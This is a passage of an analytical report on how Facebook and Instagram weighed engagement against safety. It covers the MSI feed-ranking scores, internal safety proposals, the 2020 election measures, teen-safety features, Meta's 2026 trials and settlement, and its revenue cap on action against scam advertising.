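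The two motives are compatible. An employee in a training video expressed both, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and then saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The concern about losing users helps explain why Facebook judged the new feed by a score for activity, called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. If well-being had been the only aim, it could have asked people how they felt after using the feed.

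Staff had just over a month to decide how many points each action should earn. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes their method using an internal note from December 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The points therefore partly measured what would get users to post again. Many of the people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with enough added text still earned the top score. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was based on considerable research and that the company had run three tests before launch.

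### Why an argument scored well

A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five different words to qualify. (The published accounts disagree about accepting an event invitation, which earned either 15 or 30.) Take two invented posts, a holiday photograph and a political provocation:

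| Action | Points each | Photograph | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 40 likes: 40 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 hearts: 50 | 30 angry faces: 150 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 comments: 150 | 20 comments: 600 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | none | 5 reshares: 150 |
| Total | | 215 actions, 400 points | 95 actions, 940 points |

The provocative post gets more than twice the points from less than half as many actions. A five-word insult earns as many points as a five-word condolence, and when two people keep answering each other, each reply adds 30 points.

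Facebook adjusted the score according to who was interacting, multiplying the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If all the activity on the provocative post comes from strangers, its total drops to 282 and the photograph scores higher. If it comes from members of the same group, the post still scores 470. Public posts can also make up for the discount by drawing more interactions. In 2018 a BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If every comment had been long enough to count and had come from a stranger, the comments alone would have been worth 144,000 points.

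News Feed also has to rank a post before most users have seen it. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts each person might want to interact with. Facebook could therefore rank a post higher if it seemed likely to start an argument, even before the argument began.

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". His company had lost traffic after the ranking change and had an interest in reversing it. Facebook's own analysis that November gave his complaint some support. It found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe.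 One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own attacks, so the estimate is weak evidence that the ranking caused them, but it shows that Facebook had heard the complaint.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and added, "That's why we have an integrity team." His answer holds only if the team could fix what it found. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

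### The boost for long chains of reshares

The ranking included a component that employees called "downstream MSI". It moved a post up in a user's feed if the software predicted that the post would collect comments and shares as it spread from that user to others. A user with little interest in a rumour might still see it near the top because others were likely to pass it on.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. His colleagues later focused on the downstream boost, which ranked a post higher if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it was passed along. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook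 made the change for those posts in the spring of 2020.

The fix relied on software to recognise civic and health posts, which it often could not do in many countries. Haugen later testified that Facebook's integrity systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six languages. In an internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff who worked on violence in "at-risk countries" proposed to test removing the boost from all posts there, whatever their subject. The month-long trial would compare this change with two other ways of slowing reshares. The staff thought such measures were easier to defend because nobody had to judge individual posts. They planned to count inflammatory posts and misinformation, and to check the effect on MSI and sessions.

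Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented a broader version to Zuckerberg and described his answer in an April 2020 memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing, but she wrote that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is a cap rule, but the memo as reported gave no number for "material", so engineers who wanted to launch the change would have had to guess how much MSI they could lose.

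Haugen gave the Senate a harsher version in October 2021. According to CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), she said Zuckerberg declined to remove the boost, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on overall MSI. Stepanov's memo used the word "material" instead of "any", and it is the better guide to what Zuckerberg said because it was written at the time of the meeting. Hagey and Horwitz also reported that Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Haugen suggested that Zuckerberg refused because employees' bonuses depended on MSI and many would have lost money if it fell, but she stressed that this was only her interpretation.

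Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, answered Haugen's general charge by saying, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." The company also objected that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about it. Fortune (2021) reported both replies. The objection about selection is weaker against a memo in which a manager told her colleagues what the chief executive had decided than against stray comments by staff. For the reshare boost, at least, Zuckerberg made the safety gain conditional on how much engagement would fall.

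In August 2021, 28 months after the data scientist's proposal, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

Facebook reacted sooner when MSI hurt growth. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more video. Some of the difference in speed may come from the quality of the evidence, since a fall in daily users shows up quickly and is hard to dispute, while a rise in hostility is slow and hard to measure.

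The integrity staff had more success with the angry reaction. By 2019 data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Facebook had already cut the reaction's weight to 1.5 points, and in the autumn of 2020 it planned to cut it to zero. Staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". With the angry reaction at zero and the other weights unchanged, the provocation in the table would still score 790 points, almost twice as many as the photograph, because most of its points come from comments.

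### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In November 2020 engineers and data scientists posted the results of another set of experiments, which Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described from an internal summary in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to rate a post bad if it had a large audience. The team trained software to predict which posts users would rate bad and moved those posts down the feed.

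The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

The summary has no record of an executive rejecting the stronger version. The team saw that the change reduced sessions and redesigned it without being told to, as engineers would if they expected a refusal. A limit on lost growth can work this way for years without anyone writing a memo like Stepanov's.

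Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority to make decisions. His second point does not weaken the account much, because the key sentence comes from the team's own summary. His first may be true, because users could call accurate news of a disaster bad for the world as well as hateful posts, and a strong demotion would hide both. But the team gave only the fall in sessions as its reason. The report does not give the size of the reduction in bad posts or in sessions, so outsiders cannot work out how many extra bad posts Facebook accepted for each session it kept.

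Roose and colleagues also described two projects that policy staff had stopped or restricted. One would have told users that they had interacted with false news. The other demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract hateful comments. Facebook used this tool only in groups. People familiar with the discussions said the policy team feared the effect on right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that politics or lost usage had decided either case. He said the notices had worked less well than hoped, and that the hate-bait tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. The risk of sabotage, at least, is a sound objection to the tool.

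### The 2020 election and the end of the Civic Integrity team

Facebook spent months preparing emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" plans, for a contested presidential election. A few days after the vote in November 2020, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the count were going viral. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about their journalism. The change made CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible.

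This was an emergency decision by the chief executive, like the lockdowns against Google and Snapchat, but it favoured safety. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists Haugen's documents, and titles such as "2020 Election Integrity Lockdown" suggest that staff also used the word "lockdown" for safety work. Zuckerberg approved the change although its effect on time spent was unclear, so the condition he had set in April for the reshare boost did not apply to every decision.

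Facebook also ended the measure. Employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. "There has never been a plan to make these permanent," Rosen told reporters. John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, said the company would learn from the changes even if it reversed them. There is a serious argument for a time limit, because a permanent boost would have let Facebook decide which newspapers prospered using a score the newspapers could not see. That argument applies less well to neutral measures, such as making people click on a link before they reshare it. Haugen told the Senate that she would immediately bring back the election's "soft interventions" of that kind.

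The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) listed Facebook's lifting of measures after the election among the main revelations in the whistleblower's documents. One of her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which CBS News published in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, alleged that Facebook had failed to adopt lasting measures against misinformation and extremism before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook replied that it had banned hundreds of militarised movements and removed the original Stop the Steal group, and that responsibility lay with those who broke the law and the leaders who incited them. This record does not show whether keeping the measures would have changed what happened that day.

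After the election Facebook also dissolved the Civic Integrity team and moved its staff to other parts of the company. At the hearing Senator Brian Schatz summarised Facebook's explanation that it had distributed the team's duties. Safety staff who sit with product engineers may hear of changes earlier and find it easier to influence them, but they may also end up working for a manager whose main goal is growth. Haugen called the decision a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election, and said it was when she concluded that change would need outside help. Her own group had seven people, most of them from Civic Integrity. About six months after the reorganisation, all seven left the group within six weeks, some for other jobs at Facebook. A single group is a small sample, and Haugen was one of the seven.

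Rosen defended the company's record in October 2021 by writing that hate speech had a prevalence of 0.05%, about half its level three quarters earlier. Haugen's complaint quoted internal estimates that Facebook took action on only about 2% of hate speech, or deleted less than 5% of it. These figures can all be correct, because prevalence is usually a share of what people view, while the internal estimates concern the share of hateful posts that Facebook acts on. A company can leave most such posts online and still reduce prevalence by ranking them low, so Rosen's figure, if accurate, is evidence that changes to ranking matter.

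### What experiments on the 2020 election found

In July 2023, academics working with Meta, formerly Facebook, published four papers in *Science* and *Nature* on its platforms during the 2020 election. Three reported experiments with American users between September and December 2020. One removed reshared posts from the feed, another replaced the ranking with reverse chronological order on Facebook and Instagram, and another reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. *‘It’s not simple’* (Klepper, 2023) reported that none of the changes significantly affected political polarisation.

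The reshare experiment comes closest to testing the integrity team's diagnosis. People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news and less news from untrustworthy sources, which agrees with what Facebook's data scientists had found about misinformation. They also saw more uncivil content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reshares made the feed angrier. The chronological feed did the opposite, showing people more untrustworthy content and almost half as much hateful and intolerant content.

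Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud, who led the academic team with Joshua Tucker, said this was "not the statement we would make". She and Tucker pointed to the papers' caveats about such limited changes in the last months of a campaign. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the papers' publication at *Science*, wrote to Meta that the findings did not exonerate it.

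Part of the dispute is about the feed the researchers used for comparison. Facebook's emergency measures were in force during some of the study. The boost for trusted publishers worked through the ranking, so people with a chronological feed presumably did not get it. They may have seen more untrustworthy news than other users partly because Facebook had temporarily reduced it in everyone else's feeds. If so, the experiment makes the ordinary ranking look better than it was.

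Michael Wagner, who observed the project for more than 500 hours, found that Meta had largely kept its promises to the researchers. He still objected to "independence by permission" because Meta held the data and researchers often did not know enough about its systems to ask for the right things.

Even with better access, the design also could not have tested whether the ranking changed what publishers and parties produced, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party said it had. An experiment that alters the feeds of some users leaves publishers and parties with the same incentives, and both groups of users choose from posts already shaped by those incentives. Facebook's own A/B tests have the same limit. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that three months with a different feed does little to an American adult's political opinions, but they provide almost no evidence about the complaint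 over incentives.

The experiments also give some support to Zuckerberg's caution. People with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. A company that makes a large change to ranking can lose users, who may then see similar material elsewhere. But switching to a chronological feed was a far bigger change than removing the downstream boost, and the experiments covered only the United States. Stepanov had asked Zuckerberg to extend a measure already in use in places such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where the concern was violence and the software for recognising dangerous posts was weakest.

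## Teenage users on Instagram, 2016 to 2026

At Instagram, which Meta owns, growth and safety came into conflict over teenagers. In a court brief made public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017, with the total time they spent on its products as the goal.

Much of the internal record comes from a separate lawsuit that 29 states filed in 2023. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about it, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to throw out the states' claims before trial in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). At that stage a judge must read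 the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, so her order shows what a jury could reasonably have believed and does not decide whether it was true.

When discussing Meta's profits, she cites a document that lists raising time spent by 12% among the company's goals and describes American teenagers as "key". She does not date the document or attribute the goal to Zuckerberg, so the document is consistent with the allegation about 2017 but does not confirm it.

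Other exhibits show why teenagers mattered to Meta. Its finance chief asked by email for updates on goals for teenagers, including a target number of teenage users in the millions. Another document noted that people who joined Facebook young, particularly before their teens, were more likely to stay. A third discussed showing teenagers fewer advertisements in Reels, Instagram's short videos, to increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". Meta was thus considering giving up some immediate revenue to keep teenagers on the app, and a safety proposal that reduced their use would work against that aim.

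Some employees thought the goals were causing harm. One wrote that "top down directives drive it all towards making sure people keep coming back". Another worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". These are individual opinions and do not measure harm, but they describe how a company's goals shape its product, and YouTube's engineers gave a similar account.

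### Private accounts

Only followers the owner has approved can see a private account's posts. Making teenagers' accounts private by default keeps most strangers away from them, but it also makes teenagers harder to find and follow, so they get fewer of the comments and new followers that bring them back to the app.

According to the plaintiffs' brief, Instagram's growth team estimated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if teenagers' accounts were private by default. In July 2021 Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 (under 18 in some countries), but it only sent teenagers with existing public accounts a notice about the benefits of switching. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, a set of automatic restrictions for users under 18. The restrictions also made existing accounts private for users under 16, who now needed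 a parent's permission to change the setting.

Meta reported 54 million active Teen Accounts in April 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). A loss of 1.5 million would be slightly under 3% of that. The comparison is rough because the 1.5 million estimate was made years earlier and may have covered different countries. Still, a growth team would consider 3% a very large loss, especially if it recurred every year.

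The forecast may have been wrong, as an early reading of YouTube's tabloid-video test would have been, but the order in which Instagram acted suggests that it took the forecast seriously. The 2021 version probably disrupted the app much less than changing teenagers' existing accounts would have, because new users have no followers to lose.

### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began testing a version of the app that hid how many likes other people's posts had received. Staff called it Project Daisy. Instagram hoped users would compare themselves with others less.

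Accounts of the results differ. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that a slide shown to Zuckerberg the year before had reported no change in overall well-being. Executives still argued for a launch because the press and parents would see it as a sign that the company cared. The plaintiffs' brief alleges instead that Meta's researchers had found hidden likes made people less likely to feel worse about themselves, and that Meta backed away after tests showed the change hurt its metrics, including advertising revenue. Both accounts could be accurate, since hiding likes could make people less likely to feel worse after seeing someone else's popular post without changing their overall well-being.

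In May 2021 Instagram let all users hide like counts but left them visible by default. This is weaker evidence that Instagram put growth ahead of safety than the delay over private accounts, because it was doubtful that hiding the counts helped users. But if Meta launched the feature partly for publicity, an optional version was attractive because Meta could announce it to parents while the many users who never change a setting went on using the app as before.

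### Take a Break

Instagram introduced another optional feature, Take a Break, later in 2021. It shows users a message suggesting a pause after a set time on the app. Mosseri, who had moved from News Feed to run Instagram in 2018, wrote in a blog post around that time that "more than 90%" of the feature's users kept it on.

He did not mention how few teenagers used the reminder. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reported that, according to an internal document shown in court in August 2026, only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. If both figures described the same group, about 18 in every 1,000 teenagers would have used the reminder and 16 or 17 would have kept it on. The feature could therefore have had almost no effect on teenagers as a whole, despite the published number. Under questioning from Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado,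 Mosseri confirmed that parents could not have known at the time that only 1% to 2% of teenagers would use it, and that Meta had not disclosed the figure.

Mosseri told the court that the messages "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. He considered the low initial uptake "entirely moot" because Meta turned the feature on for all Teen Accounts in late 2024. Slothouber pointed out that Meta did this after the states had sued. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, although the timing alone cannot prove that it did. The default also settles less than Mosseri suggested, because teenagers will see the reminder but can dismiss it and keep scrolling. The share of accounts with the feature turned on is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone spends less time on Instagram.

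The judge cited an internal document suggesting that tools such as Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". Another document described such tools, including Teen Accounts, as part of a "public affairs strategy to improve parental alignment". The states argued that the tools were a public relations stunt. The documents partly support this, but a company can want good publicity for a feature that also works, and Teen Accounts changed default settings that had real consequences.

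A tool that helped teenagers manage their time might even have helped growth. In a 2023 presentation, Instagram staff reported that 56% of the teenagers they surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is a correlation, and unhappy users may have several reasons for leaving. But a team judged on time spent each quarter would see usage fall immediately, while any gain from users who stayed instead of quitting would appear much later.

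### What Zuckerberg and Mosseri knew

At least some of the research reached Zuckerberg, who received two emails in 2019 with findings about "problematic use", which researchers define as feeling unable to control one's use and believing that it harms one's life. One email, copied to Mosseri, also referred to "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook had a negative effect on well-being. Zuckerberg answered yes under oath when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

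Mosseri told Congress in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Meta defended such statements by arguing that the main diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction and that the science is uncertain. It also argued that some employees' beliefs do not prove what an executive knew. The last point has some force, because one of the most quoted messages in the case is a single employee's account of Mosseri's reaction. The employee called Instagram "a drug" and claimed that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine at a review. The judge found the emails and the rest of the evidence sufficient for a trial over what the executives knew. She also noted that the executives' denials were general and did not refer to any medical diagnosis.

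While Mosseri was on the stand, Slothouber showed him messages between Instagram employees who were preparing a presentation for him about problematic content that teenagers saw. Meta's lawyers had advised the employees to limit the data in it because of Mosseri's "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known of the exchange and thought it made sense for the staff to want the information to be accurate. He also denied a cover-up, saying "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

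His explanation about accuracy does not really fit the advice described in the messages, which was to leave a number out rather than check it. The advice was unrelated to growth. Bergen's sources at YouTube had described a similar fear that knowing about bad videos would create legal liability. The prospect of lawsuits can therefore lead staff to tell executives less.

### Arturo Béjar's testimony

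Arturo Béjar, the states' first witness, ran engineering teams at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, working largely on cyberbullying. He returned as a contractor with Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the app. In October 2021, after Frances Haugen's documents became public, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety and well-being. Béjar emailed him to raise safety concerns.

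Béjar testified at trial that Meta made product changes to improve safety only if Zuckerberg ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Zuckerberg's live-video lockdown of 2016 supports Béjar's claim about speed.

Béjar called the optional safety tools "designed to fail" and, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), compared them to an air bag that the driver has to switch on before every journey. The 1.8% figure supports his claim that the tool failed, but it does not show that anyone designed it to fail. Companies often start with an optional version to see whether people object. Meta left the feature optional for about three years, which is harder to defend.

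Cross-examination by Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, showed the limits of what Béjar could know. Béjar had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times, but did not work directly with him during his second period at the company, and as a contractor he lacked access to some resources. He agreed that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, including people he respected, and that none of the safety risks he had worked on had been solved. Béjar has been a key witness against Meta at four trials, so his account is practised, but not necessarily false.

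He said that Meta followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy on children under 13, whom its rules exclude. There were "no goals, no metrics" for checking users it suspected of being too young, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. The evidence in the judge's order is more mixed. Meta suspended Facebook accounts whose owners tried to change their birth date to one under 13, reviewed reports from other users, and looked for other accounts belonging to children it had already identified. But one internal document discussed children under 13 as a market, noting that Facebook had about five million American visitors of that age a month on the web and that "Google+ is way behind in this segment".

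Meta's lawyers told the court that the company was sensitive to the risks for teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public. Mosseri said "There are no silver bullets to problems like this" and that Take a Break was only one of many features. Béjar's admission that nobody had solved these risks supports him. The difficulty of the problem is a better defence of Instagram's record on bullying, which software recognises poorly, than of its default settings. Instagram knew how to make an account private or turn on a reminder, and only had to decide whether to accept the trade-off.

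### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in one week of March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found it liable under state law in a case over claims that it enabled child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed penalties of $5,000 each, totaling $375 million. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm, bringing the total to $942 million. The court also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

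On 25 March the Los Angeles jury in the case against Meta and YouTube awarded the young woman $6 million. Snap and TikTok were also defendants, but CGTN (2026) reported that both settled on undisclosed terms before the trial. The award is trivial for companies of this size, and the verdict matters more as a guide to how the thousands of similar claims brought by individuals and school districts may be decided.

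In these verdicts, juries found that Meta broke consumer law in one case and was negligent in the other, whereas the states' claims in Oakland are allegations. Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict. Neither jury had to decide whether Zuckerberg had ranked growth above safety, or whether a particular proposal had failed because it would have reduced the number of users.

The Oakland trial began on 18 August with four of the 29 states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The jury would have given only an advisory view, and the judge would have decided liability and penalties. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify, and denied all liability. Meta accepted that it had not followed the notice and consent rules of the federal law on children's data, and the judge had already ruled for the states on that point. She left for trial the question of whether the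 law applied to Meta's platforms at all.

### How much Meta will pay, and to whom

News reports gave totals between $16.8 billion and $18 billion, and the number of states also varied. PPC Land worked through the exhibits to the agreement, which contain these sums:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states and territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
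| Separate claims over Facebook users' data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion | none |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | none |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The two totals add up to $17.21 billion. Without the legal costs, the maximum is about $17.1 billion, as reported in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and the minimum is $12.1 billion, as MLex (2026) reported. California's attorney general rounded the maximum to $17 billion. FOX 10 Phoenix's figure of $16.8 billion is close to the sum of the ten instalments alone. Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes more than $1 billion that it agreed to pay Texas in a separate deal.

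Most of the confusion over the number of states also comes from Texas, which has a separate deal. The main agreement covers 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives that number. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives 52, including Texas, and reports of 48 states presumably include Texas too. Florida and New Mexico are outside both deals.

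The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought this unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The money alone is unlikely to change how Meta values a teenager's time. Limits on use could, because they reduce the usage that its product teams have been trying to increase.

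### The part that depends on competitors

Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar terms. The first reports differed on how much each rival would have to pay. Ortutay and Chan wrote that YouTube and TikTok would have to split a matching sum, while States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reported that each would have to pay it in full.

The agreement, as PPC Land describes it, is closer to the second version and adds a third company, Snap. All three must come under equivalent limits on teenagers' time, through a binding commitment, a law or a voluntary change certified by an independent auditor. They must also accept equally strict age checks. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state. A group of states can meet this payment condition together. If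 a state has not met the terms within ten years, Meta keeps that state's conditional money.

If the rivals adopt the limits, Meta's own limits become stricter. The daily limit changes from two hours across both apps to one hour on each, and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine.

Meta justifies the condition by arguing that teenagers restricted on one app will move to another. The 2020 chronological-feed experiment lends this some support, since users shifted to TikTok and YouTube, although they were adults. The condition also makes a protection the states considered worthwhile depend on three other companies. It gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue those companies. Meta would have to pay more if the states succeeded, so its public appeal to TikTok and YouTube to join was not simply a way to avoid paying.

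### What changes in the apps

Teenagers in the participating states will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax either restriction. Meta must silence most notifications overnight and during school hours. It must interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes without a break. Teenagers will also lose filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

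Seven years after Project Daisy's first tests, the settlement requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, and only a supervising parent can restore them. It also requires pauses based on the same idea as Take a Break. These must be at least as prominent as agreed examples, and Meta must give an independent auditor data on how they perform among the heaviest users, which is a better test than the share of people who leave a feature on.

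The two-hour limit has large exceptions, although some news reports called it a "hard cap". It does not count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that the video exception gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos, although the agreement forbids Meta to recommend them when a teenager reaches the limit. The main time limits last only five years unless the rivals join, while most other terms last ten.

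The limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must begin age checks that stay within set error rates. A method bought from another company may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Those teenagers could still escape every restriction. Meta's own methods are allowed higher error rates at first. Stricter checks would catch more teenagers but burden other users more. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the settlement already subjects all users to "invasive age assurance".

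Béjar called the deal a "significant milestone" but argued that it "allows Meta to define harm". In an interview for *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), he compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. The comparison is too strong, because many teenagers also use the app to talk to friends, but his underlying objection is sound. The agreement restricts how long teenagers see recommended posts much more tightly than it restricts what Meta recommends, and for harmful content it relies largely on policies that Meta wrote and says it already follows.

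Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the settlement weaker than what his state had won. The number of hours does not explain his view, because the settlement allows two hours a day by default, while New Mexico's ceiling of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day.

The agreement also forbids false or misleading statements about how well safety features for teenagers work. If Meta again claimed that more than 90% of users kept Take a Break on, without mentioning the 1.8% figure, it might well break that rule. Enforcement would be slow, however, because a majority of a committee of six attorneys general's offices must consent, and Meta gets 30 days' notice and a chance to correct the statement. The auditor has no role in enforcement.

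Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day. Meta's first payments were due by 26 September, and the two sides had until late October to choose an auditor. As of early December 2026, Meta is not yet required to have any of the main restrictions on teenagers' time in place. It must introduce the pauses and the chronological feed by late December, and the daily limit and overnight block by late February 2027. The auditor's first public summary is not expected before the autumn of 2027.

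## The revenue limit on Meta's action against scam advertising

The Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers worked under a cap rule with a stated limit. According to an internal document from February 2025, the team could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Staff who wanted to weaken Facebook's reshare boost in 2020, by contrast, had to guess how much engagement Zuckerberg would give up.

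Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the document in November 2025 and published further reports in December, one of them with Engen Tham. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles, which draw on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote over four years. Reuters chose which passages to quote, but Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, mostly disputed their meaning rather than their authenticity.

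### Scores, bans and penalty bids

Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Meta lets likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising but charges them more.

If a ban were the only option, a 95% threshold would suit a company that believed that banning one honest advertiser was as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones keep advertising. Some caution is reasonable, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook. But if the scores are accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them.

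Meta introduced the higher prices, which staff called "penalty bids", in 2024. Advertisers compete for space in an auction. If an honest shop bids $8 for a batch of views and Meta requires a suspected scammer to bid 50% more than any rival, the scammer has to pay $12. A scammer who expects to make $10 from those views drops out, and the shop gets the space. One who expects to make $20 stays in, and Meta collects $12 instead of $8. The penalty drives out the least profitable scams first, and those that remain may take the most from their victims.

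Meta earned more from each scam ad it still sold, which partly offset the revenue it lost on those it no longer sold. Stone said that tests in the following months showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, penalty bids did some good and did not make Meta extra money.

Meta also tolerated more violations from advertisers who spent more. It blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

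### How much the limit allowed

Meta's revenue was about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the 0.15% limit came to about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and explained that the limit covered lost revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ads that Meta blocked by mistake. Banning a real scammer therefore counted as much toward the limit as banning an honest advertiser who spent the same amount.

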